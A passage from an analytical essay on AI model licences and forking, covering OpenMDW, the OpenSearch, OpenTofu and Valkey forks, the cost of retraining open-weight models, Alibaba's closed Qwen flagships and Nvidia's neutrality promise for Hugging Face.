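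Few companies take in $10 billion a year, so for nearly everyone the licence works like MIT. Companies above that threshold include the big cloud providers, some of which compete with Z.ai. The clause Brand and Lambert quote lets Z.ai "reasonably" determine the review's scope and method, and the word "reasonably" gives a rejected company some ground to object. They also point out that the English text doesn't define "affiliates". A small host with a large investor therefore can't easily tell whether the investor's revenue counts.

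Developers borrow these clauses from each other. In July 2025, Moonshot added a paragraph to the MIT licence for Kimi K2 that required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The Qwen Community License has the same two thresholds. MiniMax's $20 million threshold is for annual revenue, so it is only a twelfth as high.

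A model's licence conditions also apply to its derivatives. In August 2026 Nvidia published a compressed version of the large Qwen3.8 model under the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, with a link to Alibaba's original (NVIDIA, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4*, 2026). Nvidia can set terms for its own contribution, but it can't waive Alibaba's conditions unless Alibaba has agreed. A large hosting company that read only Nvidia's terms could miss that it also needs a licence from Alibaba.

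### A common licence for models

A lawyer approving ten models may have to read ten different licences. The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source projects, introduced OpenMDW in 2025 to reduce that work. It is a permissive licence for everything in a model release, including weights, code, documentation and data. Version 1.0 grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights, so users needn't know which of these protects the weights.

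The foundation published version 1.1 on 28 May 2026. On the same day, Nvidia announced that it would use OpenMDW for future releases in its Nemotron, Cosmos, Isaac GR00T and Ising model families. Earlier models in those families kept their old licences. The compressed Qwen model isn't part of any of those families, which may be why Nvidia used its own agreement for it.

By the end of August, 12 publishers had released models under OpenMDW, according to the project's own count in *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026). The count covers 48 release groups, each consisting of a model and its close variants, and excludes copies and conversions by other people. Nvidia published 30 of the groups, or 62.5%, and the other 11 publishers account for the remaining 18. Those 11 include the American developers Arcee AI, which moved its Trinity family to the licence, and Poolside,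 which used it for its Laguna 2.1 coding models.

Cross also found that the licence listed on a model's page can be wrong. The page for OpenSeek-Small-v1, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has at times listed a different licence from the one in its repository, OpenMDW. A company that picks models with a hub's licence filter should open the licence file and keep a copy of it with the weights.

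A neutral licence reduces any one company's control over the models released under it. Nvidia can't add a revenue threshold to OpenMDW, and it can't reserve hosting for itself as Alibaba did with Flash-Next. Its 62.5% share gives it no say over the text, which belongs to the Linux Foundation. If Nvidia dropped the licence, users of its 30 groups would keep the permission they already have.

Apache 2.0 already provides most of this. A non-profit, the Apache Software Foundation, publishes it, and company lawyers have known it for two decades. OpenMDW fits data and weights better than Apache 2.0, which was written for software, and the better fit matters most if copyright turns out not to cover weights. OpenMDW also deals explicitly with a model's outputs. These advantages are modest, and adopting it means learning another licence.

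OpenMDW covers only the materials a developer chooses to publish. A company can use it and still withhold the training data, and it can release its next model under another licence or not at all. The same is true of every licence in the table, because permission to use one model does not oblige its owner to make or publish another. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reported that Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed. The Apache licences on Alibaba's earlier models gave their users no grounds to object. To hold a developer to a future release, someone would need a separate contract with it or enough votes on the body that decides.

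## Forks of relicensed software and what they achieved

Users with no contract or votes can still copy the last open version and continue developing it without the owner. Companies did this after three licence changes between 2021 and 2024, and all three forks were still active in 2026.

### Three licence changes

Elasticsearch is a search engine that companies build into their websites and internal systems. Elastic developed it under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Amazon sold it as a hosted service on its cloud. On 3 February 2021, Elastic replaced that licence with a choice of two stricter ones, its own Elastic License and the Server Side Public License (SSPL). The SSPL requires anyone who offers the software as a service to also publish the source code of all the supporting software (FOSS Force, 2024). Elastic said it made the change because Amazon profited from Elasticsearch without following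 open-source norms of collaboration. Amazon forked version 7.10.2, which was still under Apache 2.0, and launched the fork as OpenSearch on 12 April. Amazon owned OpenSearch until September 2024.

Terraform sets up servers and networks from text files that describe them. On 10 August 2023 its owner, HashiCorp, switched it from the Mozilla Public License, an open-source licence, to the Business Source License (BSL). The BSL lets anyone read and change the code but restricts some commercial uses, and each version becomes open source after four years at most, according to *Open Source at a Crossroads* (2025). HashiCorp explained that "commercial open source models need to evolve" (quoted in Robertson, *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?*, 2026). It wanted to stop rivals from selling competing products while contributing little to the code.

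Some of those rivals were small companies, such as Spacelift and env0, that sold services built around Terraform. Their manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse the decision drew support from more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals. HashiCorp hadn't replied by 25 August, so they announced a fork. The fork, owned by the Linux Foundation, launched as OpenTofu on 5 September, 26 days after the licence change.

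Redis keeps data in memory so that websites can fetch it quickly. In 2018 the company of the same name promised that the program would always stay under the BSD licence, which is permissive like MIT. On 20 March 2024 it replaced BSD with a choice between the SSPL and a licence of its own that forbids offering Redis as a hosted service. It complained that cloud providers "commoditize Redis' investments and its open source community". Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said he wouldn't be surprised if Amazon sponsored a fork.

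On 28 March, eight days after Redis announced its licence change, the Linux Foundation launched Valkey, a fork that continued from Redis 7.2.4 under the BSD licence. Six engineers from large technology companies started it, according to Techzine's *Valkey the open source Redis fork built for true community governance*. One of them, Madelyn Olson of Amazon, had been one of two Redis maintainers, out of five, who didn't work for Redis. The founders were probably quick because they already knew the code.

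### Who did the work before and after

Dawn Foster's *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) compares the contributors to all six projects. Foster directs data science at CHAOSS, which measures the health of open-source communities. The Linux Foundation hosts CHAOSS and has hosted all three forks since September 2024. But Foster published her data and code, so others can check the counts.

She collected the commits, or accepted changes, in each project's main GitHub repository. To identify employers, she used the company names in people's profiles and their email addresses, then filled gaps from LinkedIn, web searches and conversations with people who knew the projects. This was slow, so she did the manual part only for contributors who had made at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, or at least five for the other four projects.

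The table covers only these active contributors. The percentages are shares of all lines added and deleted in the repository, including work by less active contributors, so they don't add up to 100. For OpenTofu and Valkey, the last two columns combine companies that Foster listed separately.

| Project and period | Main company's active contributors | Lines added / deleted | Other active contributors | Lines added / deleted |
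|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before the change | Elastic: 67 people, 6,477 commits | 96% / 97% | 3 people, 94 commits | under 1% / under 1% |
| Elasticsearch, year after | Elastic: 65 people, 5,668 commits | 96% / 98% | 2 people, 47 commits | under 1% / under 1% |
| Elasticsearch, August 2023 to August 2024 | Elastic: 99 people, 7,616 commits | 95% / 97% | 1 person, 11 commits | under 1% / under 1% |
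| OpenSearch, first year | Amazon: 7 people, 246 commits | 80% / 91% | 2 people, 110 commits | 7% / 4% |
| OpenSearch, last year under Amazon | Amazon: 40 people, 923 commits | 63% / 65% | 6 people, 242 commits | 11% / 13% |
| Terraform, year before the change | HashiCorp: 21 people, 971 commits | 93% / 95% | 2 people, 13 commits | under 1% / under 1% |
| Terraform, year after | HashiCorp: 24 people, 1,620 commits | 90% / 93% | 2 people, 18 commits | under 1% / under 1% |
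| OpenTofu, first year | Spacelift: 10 people, 328 commits | 55% / 69% | 21 people, 212 commits | 29% / 18% |
| Redis, year before the change | Redis: 6 people, 164 commits | 80% / 74% | 12 people, 319 commits | 12% / 15% |
| Redis, six months after | Redis: 7 people, 154 commits | 75% / 72% | nobody | none |
| Valkey, first six months | Amazon: 13 people, 149 commits | 18% / 9% | 16 people, 292 commits | 60% / 65% |

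Elastic and HashiCorp had almost no outside contributors, so their licence changes affected users far more than developers. Redis lost all of its active outside contributors after its licence change. Before the change, 12 people from companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson had made 54% of the commits. A few of them made one to three more commits shortly afterwards, probably to finish work in progress.

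Many of these people moved to Valkey. Of its 29 active contributors in the first six months, 18 had worked on Redis. Google added 41% of the early lines of code, but most of those came from two formatting changes. In *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (2026), Foster later extended the count to Valkey's whole first year and found 52 active contributors from 13 companies, including 22 people who had worked on Redis.

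The other two forks had much less experience with the original software to draw on. Nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before its license change later worked on OpenSearch, five of them Amazon employees. None of OpenTofu's contributors had worked on Terraform.

### Did it matter who owned the fork?

Foster found that the two forks under the Linux Foundation, Valkey and OpenTofu, had contributors from a wider range of companies than OpenSearch had under Amazon. Valkey had a head start because it inherited contributors who had already worked together on Redis. OpenTofu is the fairer comparison for OpenSearch, since both began almost from scratch. In its first year, OpenSearch had two active contributors from outside Amazon, while OpenTofu had 21 from outside Spacelift, across ten organisations.

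Part of that difference comes from the different commit thresholds. Six of OpenTofu's 11 organisations had a single active contributor with five or six commits, too few to meet the ten-commit threshold used for OpenSearch. Under that threshold, OpenTofu would have at most five organisations, which is still more than OpenSearch had.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index accounts for each company's share of the work. Calculated from the active contributors' commits, the index is about 0.21 for Valkey and 0.41 for OpenTofu, equivalent to 4.8 and 2.4 firms of equal size. It is roughly 0.65 for OpenSearch in its last year under Amazon, equivalent to 1.5 firms.

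Foster concluded that OpenSearch was gradually becoming more diverse, because Amazon's share of the lines added fell from 80% to 63%. But the share of all commits made by Amazon's active contributors rose from 34% in the first year to 49% in the last, which suggests the opposite. Some of that increase may come from Amazon employees who weren't counted at first because they had made fewer than ten commits. Either way, Amazon was still doing most of the work that Foster could trace to an employer.

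Three cases can't show that a neutral owner brings in more companies. Amazon started OpenSearch alone, while several companies started each of the other two. Rivals who want to share a project will look for an owner that none of them controls, so the foundation may be a result of having several companies involved rather than the cause. Foster also chose projects whose forks had lasted, so her data don't cover forks that failed under either kind of owner. Finally, commits measure labour but not who can overrule whom, which is what capture depends on.

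The OpenSearch fork changed owners on 16 September 2024, when Amazon handed it to the Linux Foundation. The project's premier members now include AWS (Amazon's cloud business), IBM, SAP and Uber, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSearch Software Foundation Welcomes BigData Boutique, OpenSource Connections and Resolve Technology*. The programme of Berlin Buzzwords (2026), a developer conference, lists more than 3,300 contributors from over 400 organisations after the move.

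The larger figure isn't directly comparable with the six active outsiders because it has no ten-commit threshold. Techzine's *OpenSearch doubles downloads as open source alternative to Elasticsearch* reported that total downloads rose from 700 million to 1.4 billion after the handover. A running total can only rise, but this one rose faster than before. Someone would have to repeat Foster's count to find out whether Amazon's share of the work has fallen.

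### The owners' case against cloud providers

The owners of relicensed software argue that they pay for most of the development while cloud providers use the code for free. A cloud provider already has the data centres and the customers, so it can sell a hosted version more easily than the company that wrote the program. In *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete”*, a Redis representative told ITPro that without relicensing, the company could not compete with Amazon and Google. He said one large American company had used Redis for years before discovering that it was paying Google for it.

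Foster agrees that large cloud companies often contribute less than they gain. Her figures support Elastic's complaint well, because outsiders did almost none of the work on a program that Amazon was selling. They support Redis's complaint less well, because outsiders made most of the commits, although Redis employees wrote most of the new lines, partly through a few very large changes. HashiCorp could fairly say that it did nearly all the work on Terraform, but the companies that forked it were mostly smaller than HashiCorp.

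The forks gave cloud providers more influence, as some owners had feared. In *The Shifting Power Dynamics in Open Source* (2025), Foster points out that a fork moves power towards contributors, many of whom work for large cloud companies. Amazon benefited directly from the Valkey fork. AWS's *Valkey turns two* reports that tens of thousands of customers have moved hundreds of thousands of clusters to its hosted Valkey service. A fork can protect users from the original owner and still leave them dependent on engineers employed by a much larger company.

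It isn't clear whether relicensing helped the owners financially. *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024), from the analyst firm RedMonk, covers four listed companies: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent. Their revenue grew at about the same rate after the licence changes as before. Market value rose strongly at MongoDB and moderately at Elastic, but fell at HashiCorp. None of the four was profitable. All except Confluent were RedMonk clients.

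Steady growth could mean that the new licences made no difference, or that they prevented a slowdown. RedMonk couldn't tell which, and it had no figures for Confluent from before its licence change. Its sample included no small private companies. Stannard says in *The .NET OSS Relicensing Panic Is an Incentives Problem* that IdentityServer, a login tool for Microsoft's .NET platform, has sold very well since its relicensing. This is one software developer's opinion, but the case is a reasonable warning against concluding that relicensing never pays.

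### What happened afterwards

Elastic added an open-source licence, the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), on 29 August 2024, and Redis did the same on 1 May 2025. The AGPL is a copyleft licence that also covers hosted services, so a provider that modifies the program must offer the changed source code to the people who use it. Both companies kept their other licences as alternatives.

Users regained an open-source licence, but one with more conditions than Apache 2.0 or BSD. The companies also kept the power to change the terms of later versions. HashiCorp didn't reverse its licence change, and IBM completed its purchase of the company in February 2025.

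Elastic and Redis were both losing users to the forks, which may have pushed them to return to open-source licences. But Elastic waited three and a half years, and a company can reverse a licence change without a fork. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) catalogues licence changes and other setbacks at 105 projects, mostly databases and related tools. It records a third reversal, by the maker of InfluxDB, and no fork of that program.

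Forks usually fade soon after they start, but Valkey has remained active. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey received slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of 2025, from a wider range of companies. AWS, which sells Valkey as a service, says Valkey develops at roughly twice Redis's pace, but it counted pull requests, each of which can contain several commits. RedMonk also counted 30 contributors from Amazon and at least three each from Aiven, Alibaba, ByteDance and Google. Valkey would probably survive Amazon's departure, but it would lose much of its workforce.

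OpenTofu joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in April 2025 at the entry level for new projects. It released version 1.13 in September 2026, according to Linuxiac's *OpenTofu 1.13 IaC Tool Brings Windows ARM64 Support, Smarter Planning* (2026). The same month, OpenSearch's technical steering committee reported that it had updated its election process and membership (Freedain, Schnitter and colleagues, 2026, *Driving open governance*).

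Nobody has good figures for how many people use each program, so Foster's 2026 talk uses GitHub stars and copies as a rough substitute. By that measure, the original projects are still in use but have lost some users to the forks, with Terraform and Redis losing more than Elasticsearch.

### What made these forks credible

Most relicensed projects don't get a lasting fork. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved off open-source licences since 2018, but only five lasting forks. Two of the five, OpenSearch Dashboards and OpenBao, were outside her comparison and came from the same Elastic and HashiCorp decisions as forks within it. Dmitrenko's catalogue similarly lists 16 moves to restrictive licences and three forks in response.

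MongoDB is the best-known relicensed program without a fork. In October 2018 the company moved its database from the AGPL to the SSPL, a new licence it had written. The database was very popular, the last AGPL version was complete, and Amazon could easily have afforded to maintain a fork of it. Instead, in January 2019 Amazon launched DocumentDB, a closed service that accepts many of the same commands. The AGPL may help explain this choice, because it would have required Amazon to publish its changes to the database, whereas Apache 2.0 and BSD let it keep improvements to OpenSearch or Valkey private.

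CockroachDB had a licence more suitable for forking, Apache 2.0, until its owner moved it to the BSL in 2019. The owner tightened the terms again in 2024. Dmitrenko records no fork after either change. No large cloud provider seems to have had a business that depended on CockroachDB, so none had much reason to pay for a fork.

Comparing these two with the successful forks suggests that a sponsor needs enough money and a business that it would lose without the fork, and that the old license terms must suit that business. Amazon already had paying customers for hosted Elasticsearch and Redis. OpenTofu's sponsors were much smaller, but their products depended on Terraform. Five of them promised 19 full-time developers between them for at least five years, according to heise's *Terraform competitor OpenTofu joins the CNCF in sandbox status*. Such a promise gives users some assurance that the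 fork will still get security fixes, at least until the sponsors' priorities change.

Outside contributors to the original project make a fork faster and safer to start, but OpenTofu managed without them. A fork can also start without a neutral owner, since OpenSearch lasted more than three years under Amazon. But a neutral owner makes it easier for competitors to contribute to the same code, because none of them has to worry that another will relicense it.

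None of this helps if the last open version is incomplete or has disappeared. In late September or early October 2026, the German company Siemens deleted the repository of OpenRadioss, a program that simulates how structures deform, and told users to move to its commercial product. Within days, the non-profit behind Rocky Linux, a free operating system, announced a fork called OpenCourant (OpenNET, *Проект Rocky Linux анонсировал OpenCourant, форк OpenRadioss*, 2026). Its contributors then had to restore missing components and get the program to build again (Hall, *Rocky Linux Rescues OpenRadioss From Siemens' Dumpster*, 2026). A complete copy kept elsewhere, with the build tools, would have spared them much of that work.

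Robertson compared seven forks from 2005 to 2024. All of them kept the code, but none kept the original name, trademark or main web address. Users can learn a new name fairly quickly, but services that the software contacts automatically are harder to replace. OpenTofu had to set up its own registry, the site from which the program downloads plug-ins. ClassicPress, a 2018 fork of the publishing software WordPress, still depends on WordPress.org's server to check for plug-in updates.

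## Whether an open-weight model can be forked

The engineers who forked Redis could write the next version by editing its source code. A person who downloads a model's weights can run and adjust the model, but usually lacks the data, code and processors the developer used to make it.

An owner that closes its next model may have less to fear from a fork than Redis or HashiCorp did. Anyone may keep and modify the last weights the owner released, but a fork restrains the owner only if it can keep pace with the owner's later models. That requires training new models, which takes data, code, computing power and skilled staff. Few groups can do this, because the weights supply none of these.

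### How far the argument holds

For most open-weight models, users' right to keep the weights is secure enough to allow a fork. Apache 2.0 makes that right permanent, and even the stricter licences let most users modify the weights they have downloaded.

Voss argues in *The Model You Cannot Fork* that forking has always required both the ability and the permission to take a system apart and rebuild it. Almost no open-weight model meets that standard, but it seems too strict. Valkey's founders continued from the existing Redis code rather than rebuilding it from nothing. The equivalent for a model is to continue training from the released weights, which takes new data and computing power but not necessarily the original data.

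A fork has to keep pace with the owner's newer models only if its users need abilities that the old weights lack. If Alibaba tried to charge for a model no better than last year's free one, customers could run the free one instead. Old weights therefore limit what an owner can charge for old abilities, even if nobody improves the weights.

The claim that keeping pace requires training is the strongest part of the argument. A programmer can fix a fault in Valkey by changing a few lines, but nobody can reliably teach a model a new programming language by editing selected weights among billions. Developers don't always train from scratch. For example, Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3. An outsider with K3's weights could try the same thing, but would have to supply the practice tasks, the training code and people who know how to run it.

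Improvements to models are also harder to combine than improvements to software. When engineers from Google and Amazon each improve Valkey, the maintainers can put both changes into the next release. Rai reported that Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, but nobody knows how to combine them into a better Qwen. People merge models that share a base, sometimes with good results, but the changes that improved one model can undo the improvements in another.

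### The cost of fine-tuning, continuing and starting again

Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures on the training of a fully open model with 32 billion weights. Ai2 used a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, and about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. That is 56 × 24 × 1,024 = 1.38 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at the paper's price of $2 an hour.

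After the release, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The extra training used about 113,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $226,000 at the same price per GPU-hour, a twelfth of the original cost.

Fine-tuning takes much less computation, which can be roughly estimated by assuming about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). *Apertus* (2025), the paper on a fully open Swiss model, reports that training the 70-billion-weight version took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and around 6 million GPU-hours, which works out to about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each GPU.

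At that speed, fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 32 billion × 100 million = 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 17 GPU-hours, or $34. Even if the first nine attempts failed, the GPU time for all ten would cost about $340.

The same method gives a rough price for a model the size of Qwen3.8-Max, which uses 95 billion of its weights for each token. Alibaba hasn't said how many tokens it trained this model on, so the estimate below uses the 36 trillion that Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* gives for that earlier model.

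| Work | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 32-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens (estimate) | 17 | $34 |
| Continue Olmo 3's reinforcement learning for 21 days | 113,000 | $226,000 |
| Train Olmo 3 Think 32B from the beginning | 1.38 million | $2.75 million |
| Pre-train Apertus 70B | about 6 million | $12 million |
| Pre-train a model the size of Qwen3.8-Max (estimate) | about 18 million | $37 million |

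These figures cover only rented processors for the successful run. They leave out salaries, data collection and nearly all the failed experiments, which a newcomer would have more of. The Apertus team used a different Nvidia processor, so $2 an hour is only approximate for its run. The team also says its 6 million GPU-hours excludes restarts and downtime, and that a realistic run would need 4,096 GPUs for about 90 days. That would be 8.8 million GPU-hours, or nearly $18 million. The Qwen estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and it excludes post-training.

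Forking software also costs money. OpenTofu's sponsors promised 19 full-time developers. Assuming each costs $150,000 a year, that comes to $2.85 million a year, slightly more than the processors for Olmo 3 cost. A group with that budget could pay for the chips to train a model of Olmo's size every year, though it would also need researchers. So the cost argument is fairly weak for mid-sized models but much stronger for a flagship, where one pre-training run would use up 13 years of that budget.

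Training a model faster costs more for anyone who has to buy the hardware, which an established developer already has. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) puts the cost of training a national model on H100s in Brazil at $8.4 million over 150 days and $13.9 million over 90, because the shorter schedule needs more processors at once. The most expensive closed models cost much more to train. Voss cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI of about $192 million for Google's Gemini Ultra and about $1 billion for the costliest run of early 2027.

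### Qwen's closed flagships

Alibaba's top line of models, Qwen Max, has been closed for nearly all its history. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the line began in January 2025 and that Alibaba released no Max weights until August 2026. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) calls Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, the company's first major model without open weights, but this overlooks the earlier Max models.

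The release dates below come from Qwen's GitHub log for open models up to August 2026, and from noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* for closed models from April to July.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| 16 February 2026 | Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | Open |
| 16 and 22 April | Qwen3.6, 35 and 27 billion weights | Open |
| 20 April | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
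| 20 May | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| 19 July | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | Closed |
| 12 August | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion weights | Open, with fewer features than the paid version |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8, 27 billion weights | Open |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| 4 December | Qwen4, 35 billion weights | Open |

Users initially lost little by being unable to download Qwen3-Max, which Artificial Analysis scored just below a smaller, open Qwen model when it came out. The restriction mattered more from April 2026, when Alibaba's new open models had at most 35 billion parameters. For almost six months, the largest open Qwen model was the one released in February.

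During this period Alibaba also lost Lin Junyang, the researcher who led Qwen. He announced his resignation on X just after midnight on 4 March, Beijing time, according to a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr quoted in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026). Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, announced his departure the same day (Caixin Global, 2026). Hui Binyuan, who worked on coding models, had left in January.

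These departures don't easily explain Alibaba's closed flagships. Lin himself led the development of Qwen3-Max, according to *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up* (Li, 2026), and that model was closed. Alibaba then opened its first Max model five months after he left. Still, former members of the team told 36Kr that Lin and Zhou Chang, who joined ByteDance in 2024, had pushed Alibaba towards openness in the first place, as KrASIA reported. Lin's departure shows how much a project's direction can depend on a few people, and forking a model's weights doesn't bring those people to the new project.

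Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told staff on 5 March that the company would keep its open-source strategy. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba planned to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable versions for paying customers. Alibaba has mostly acted in line with both statements since.

Users could keep the February model and fine-tune it, use a smaller Qwen3.6, pay Alibaba for the closed version or change supplier. No outside group seems to have trained a successor to Qwen. Similarly, Alibaba published the weights of versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Wan, its family of video models, but kept 2.5 and later versions closed. More than 100 developers supported a request on GitHub for the 2.5 weights, but Alibaba had not released them as of April. On Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models, users could get only fine-tuned and compressed copies of the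 older versions.

Switching to another supplier worked better. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, compared with 47 for the closed Qwen3.7-Max. Waiting also worked for some people. Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a home computer, scored 52 when it came out in August, less than three months after Qwen3.7-Max.

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max days after Moonshot's K3 appeared and released the weights the following month. The timing suggests that Alibaba opened its flagship because of competition from Moonshot rather than any fork, though it may have planned the release earlier.

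The change lasted for one flagship. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights on 16 November (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Alibaba promised smaller versions (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026) and released the first under Apache 2.0 within three weeks (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

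Developers who wanted a flagship model they could download still had Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. In Alibaba's own charts, as Stan describes them, Kimi K3.1 beat Qwen4-Max by 67.2 to 48.5 on one test of work in a computer terminal. But Moonshot's release didn't make Alibaba publish its weights.

### Stability AI and the Open Model Initiative

Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, provoked a dispute more like those over software. In June 2024 it published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under a non-commercial licence. Small businesses could buy commercial rights for $20 a month, with a limit of 6,000 images. Civitai banned the model from its site within days, partly because it feared the terms would give Stability control over models other people had fine-tuned. In early July Stability gave way and allowed free commercial use by businesses with less than $1 million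 in annual revenue.

During the dispute, some of the companies that depended on Stable Diffusion decided to make a replacement. Keirsey, comfyanonymous and colleagues announced the Open Model Initiative in a letter signed by the heads of Civitai, Invoke, Comfy Org and LAION. Invoke and Comfy Org make image-generation software, and LAION is a non-profit that assembles training data. When the Linux Foundation (2024) took in the project that August, it named the three companies as founders but not LAION.

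The Open Model Initiative's founders wanted models with irrevocable licences that would never require users to delete anything or pay recurring fees. The initiative later moved to LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts AI projects, as an entry-level project. Its plans included working groups, a survey of what users wanted and common standards for describing models. RTInsights' *Linux Foundation Adopts Open Model Initiative to Preserve Open-Source AI* reported in October 2024 that the initiative expected to release an early model by the end of the year.

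In June 2026 the Open Model Initiative page on Hugging Face listed one model and six datasets. The model, SVQVAE, was last updated in July 2025. Its name suggests a component that compresses images into a short code. An image generator would need such a component, but it can't produce pictures from a written request alone. The initiative last updated four of the datasets, including collections of photographs and digital art, in August 2025 and the other two in 2024.

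Valkey had a working program on its first day because its founders could copy an existing one. The Open Model Initiative had a neutral home, a clear licensing policy and companies that wanted the result, but two years later that page still listed no complete model. This fits the argument that the right to copy is less useful when the next version has to be trained.

Another possible explanation is that the initiative had become less necessary. Stability had relaxed its licence, and people could go on fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL, an older model whose licence allowed commercial use. In August 2024 Black Forest Labs, a new company founded by researchers who had helped create Stable Diffusion, released an image generator called Flux, with one version under Apache 2.0. The company had its founders' expertise and $31 million from investors, and it gave users a good substitute before the initiative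 had produced anything.

### When users don't need a fork

The most practical reply to the argument is that users don't need to fork a model if they can switch to a rival's, and Flux and Kimi K3 both support this. Most programs send text to a language model and get text back, so replacing one model with another is often easier than replacing a database, unless a company would have to repeat its fine-tuning.

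Switching to another open model works only while some rival keeps publishing good weights. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* predicts that fewer companies will publish weights for models near the frontier, as the cost of building a competitive model rises from millions of dollars to billions and companies find more ways to earn money from their best work. That hasn't happened yet. Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon published very large models between late October and early December 2026.

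Rivals may also withhold weights for reasons other than money. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December. Under the policy, DeepSeek will release the weights of a model that matches the best closed models only if its tests show a sufficient safety margin. If other developers adopt similar rules, users who depend on switching could lose several alternatives at about the same time, and they have no say in these decisions.

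**Distillation**, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, can improve existing weights without the owner's help. In January 2025 DeepSeek, an outsider to both Qwen and Llama, fine-tuned several of their models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics and programming. This cost a small fraction of what a new model would.

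But DeepSeek had to train R1 before anyone could distill it. Distillation narrows the gap only after somebody has built a better model, and it requires access to that model's answers. The owner of a closed model can forbid distillation in its terms of service, limit how many answers a customer may request, or hide the reasoning steps that make the answers useful for training. A fork that relied on distillation would usually remain weaker than the model it learned from.

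**Fully open models** come closest to being forkable the way software is. With Olmo's data and code, another group could resume training from one of its checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and repeat a stage with different data instead of adding more training at the end. Ai2 itself ran the 21-day extension that produced Olmo 3.1, but the price of that run is a fair guide to what an outsider would pay for processors. Apertus and Marin offer the same possibility.

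In *Project Greenhouse* (2026), Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues at the University of Waterloo tried to train a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, without using anyone else's weights. They started from public text collections and did most of the experiments on a few GPUs. The result was competitive with rerankers built on open-weight models. They count a model as "fully open and sovereign" only if outsiders can reproduce every step from public material.

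Even this standard has a practical limit, because the team accepts common public datasets as starting points without tracing how others made them. The bigger limitation is that sorting search results is a far narrower task than what a general assistant does, and Lin and colleagues say they aren't trying to compete with the largest laboratories. They expect their early search systems to combine open parts with closed ones, perhaps with a commercial model directing the work.

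Olmo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion weights, was the best fully open model of its size in tests by its developer, Ai2. It is good enough for many uses, and an organisation that wants a model it can keep improving could reasonably choose it over a stronger one from Alibaba. The organisation would still need the staff and money to improve it. Interconnects lists Ai2 and Qwen among the laboratories that have recently lost prominent staff, and says rising costs have begun to push non-profits out of training the largest models. If Ai2 stopped developing Olmo, another group could use the published data and code to continue it, provided that group had a few hundred GPUs.

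## Promises of neutrality from a corporate owner

A group that continued Olmo would still need somewhere to publish its models, and most people who might use them look on Hugging Face. In September 2026 Nvidia, which makes the chips that most models on the site run on, agreed to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia promised to keep the site open to everyone, including makers of rival chips.

A neutrality promise is an owner's commitment to apply the same rules to everyone who depends on an asset, including the owner's competitors. The owner may well mean it, but Redis's users couldn't hold the company to its 2018 promise when it changed the licence.

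### What makes a promise binding

A promise binds an owner if someone else can enforce it after the owner changes its mind. A contract gives that power to whoever signs it. In February 2023, while Microsoft was trying to buy the games publisher Activision Blizzard, it signed a ten-year contract to bring Activision's games to Nvidia's streaming service if the purchase went through. Nvidia, which had raised concerns about the purchase, then supported it. AMD or Intel could ask Hugging Face for a similar contract, such as one guaranteeing support for their chips until 2036. But a student or a small hosting company that hadn't signed the contract would have no right to enforce it.

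A regulator's conditions on an acquisition can protect people who took no part in negotiating them. In 2011 Google bought ITA Software, whose program many travel sites used to search for flights. The US Justice Department allowed the purchase on condition that Google kept licensing the program to rival sites and stopped its own staff from misusing those sites' confidential data. A court could punish Google for a breach, but the conditions lasted only five years.

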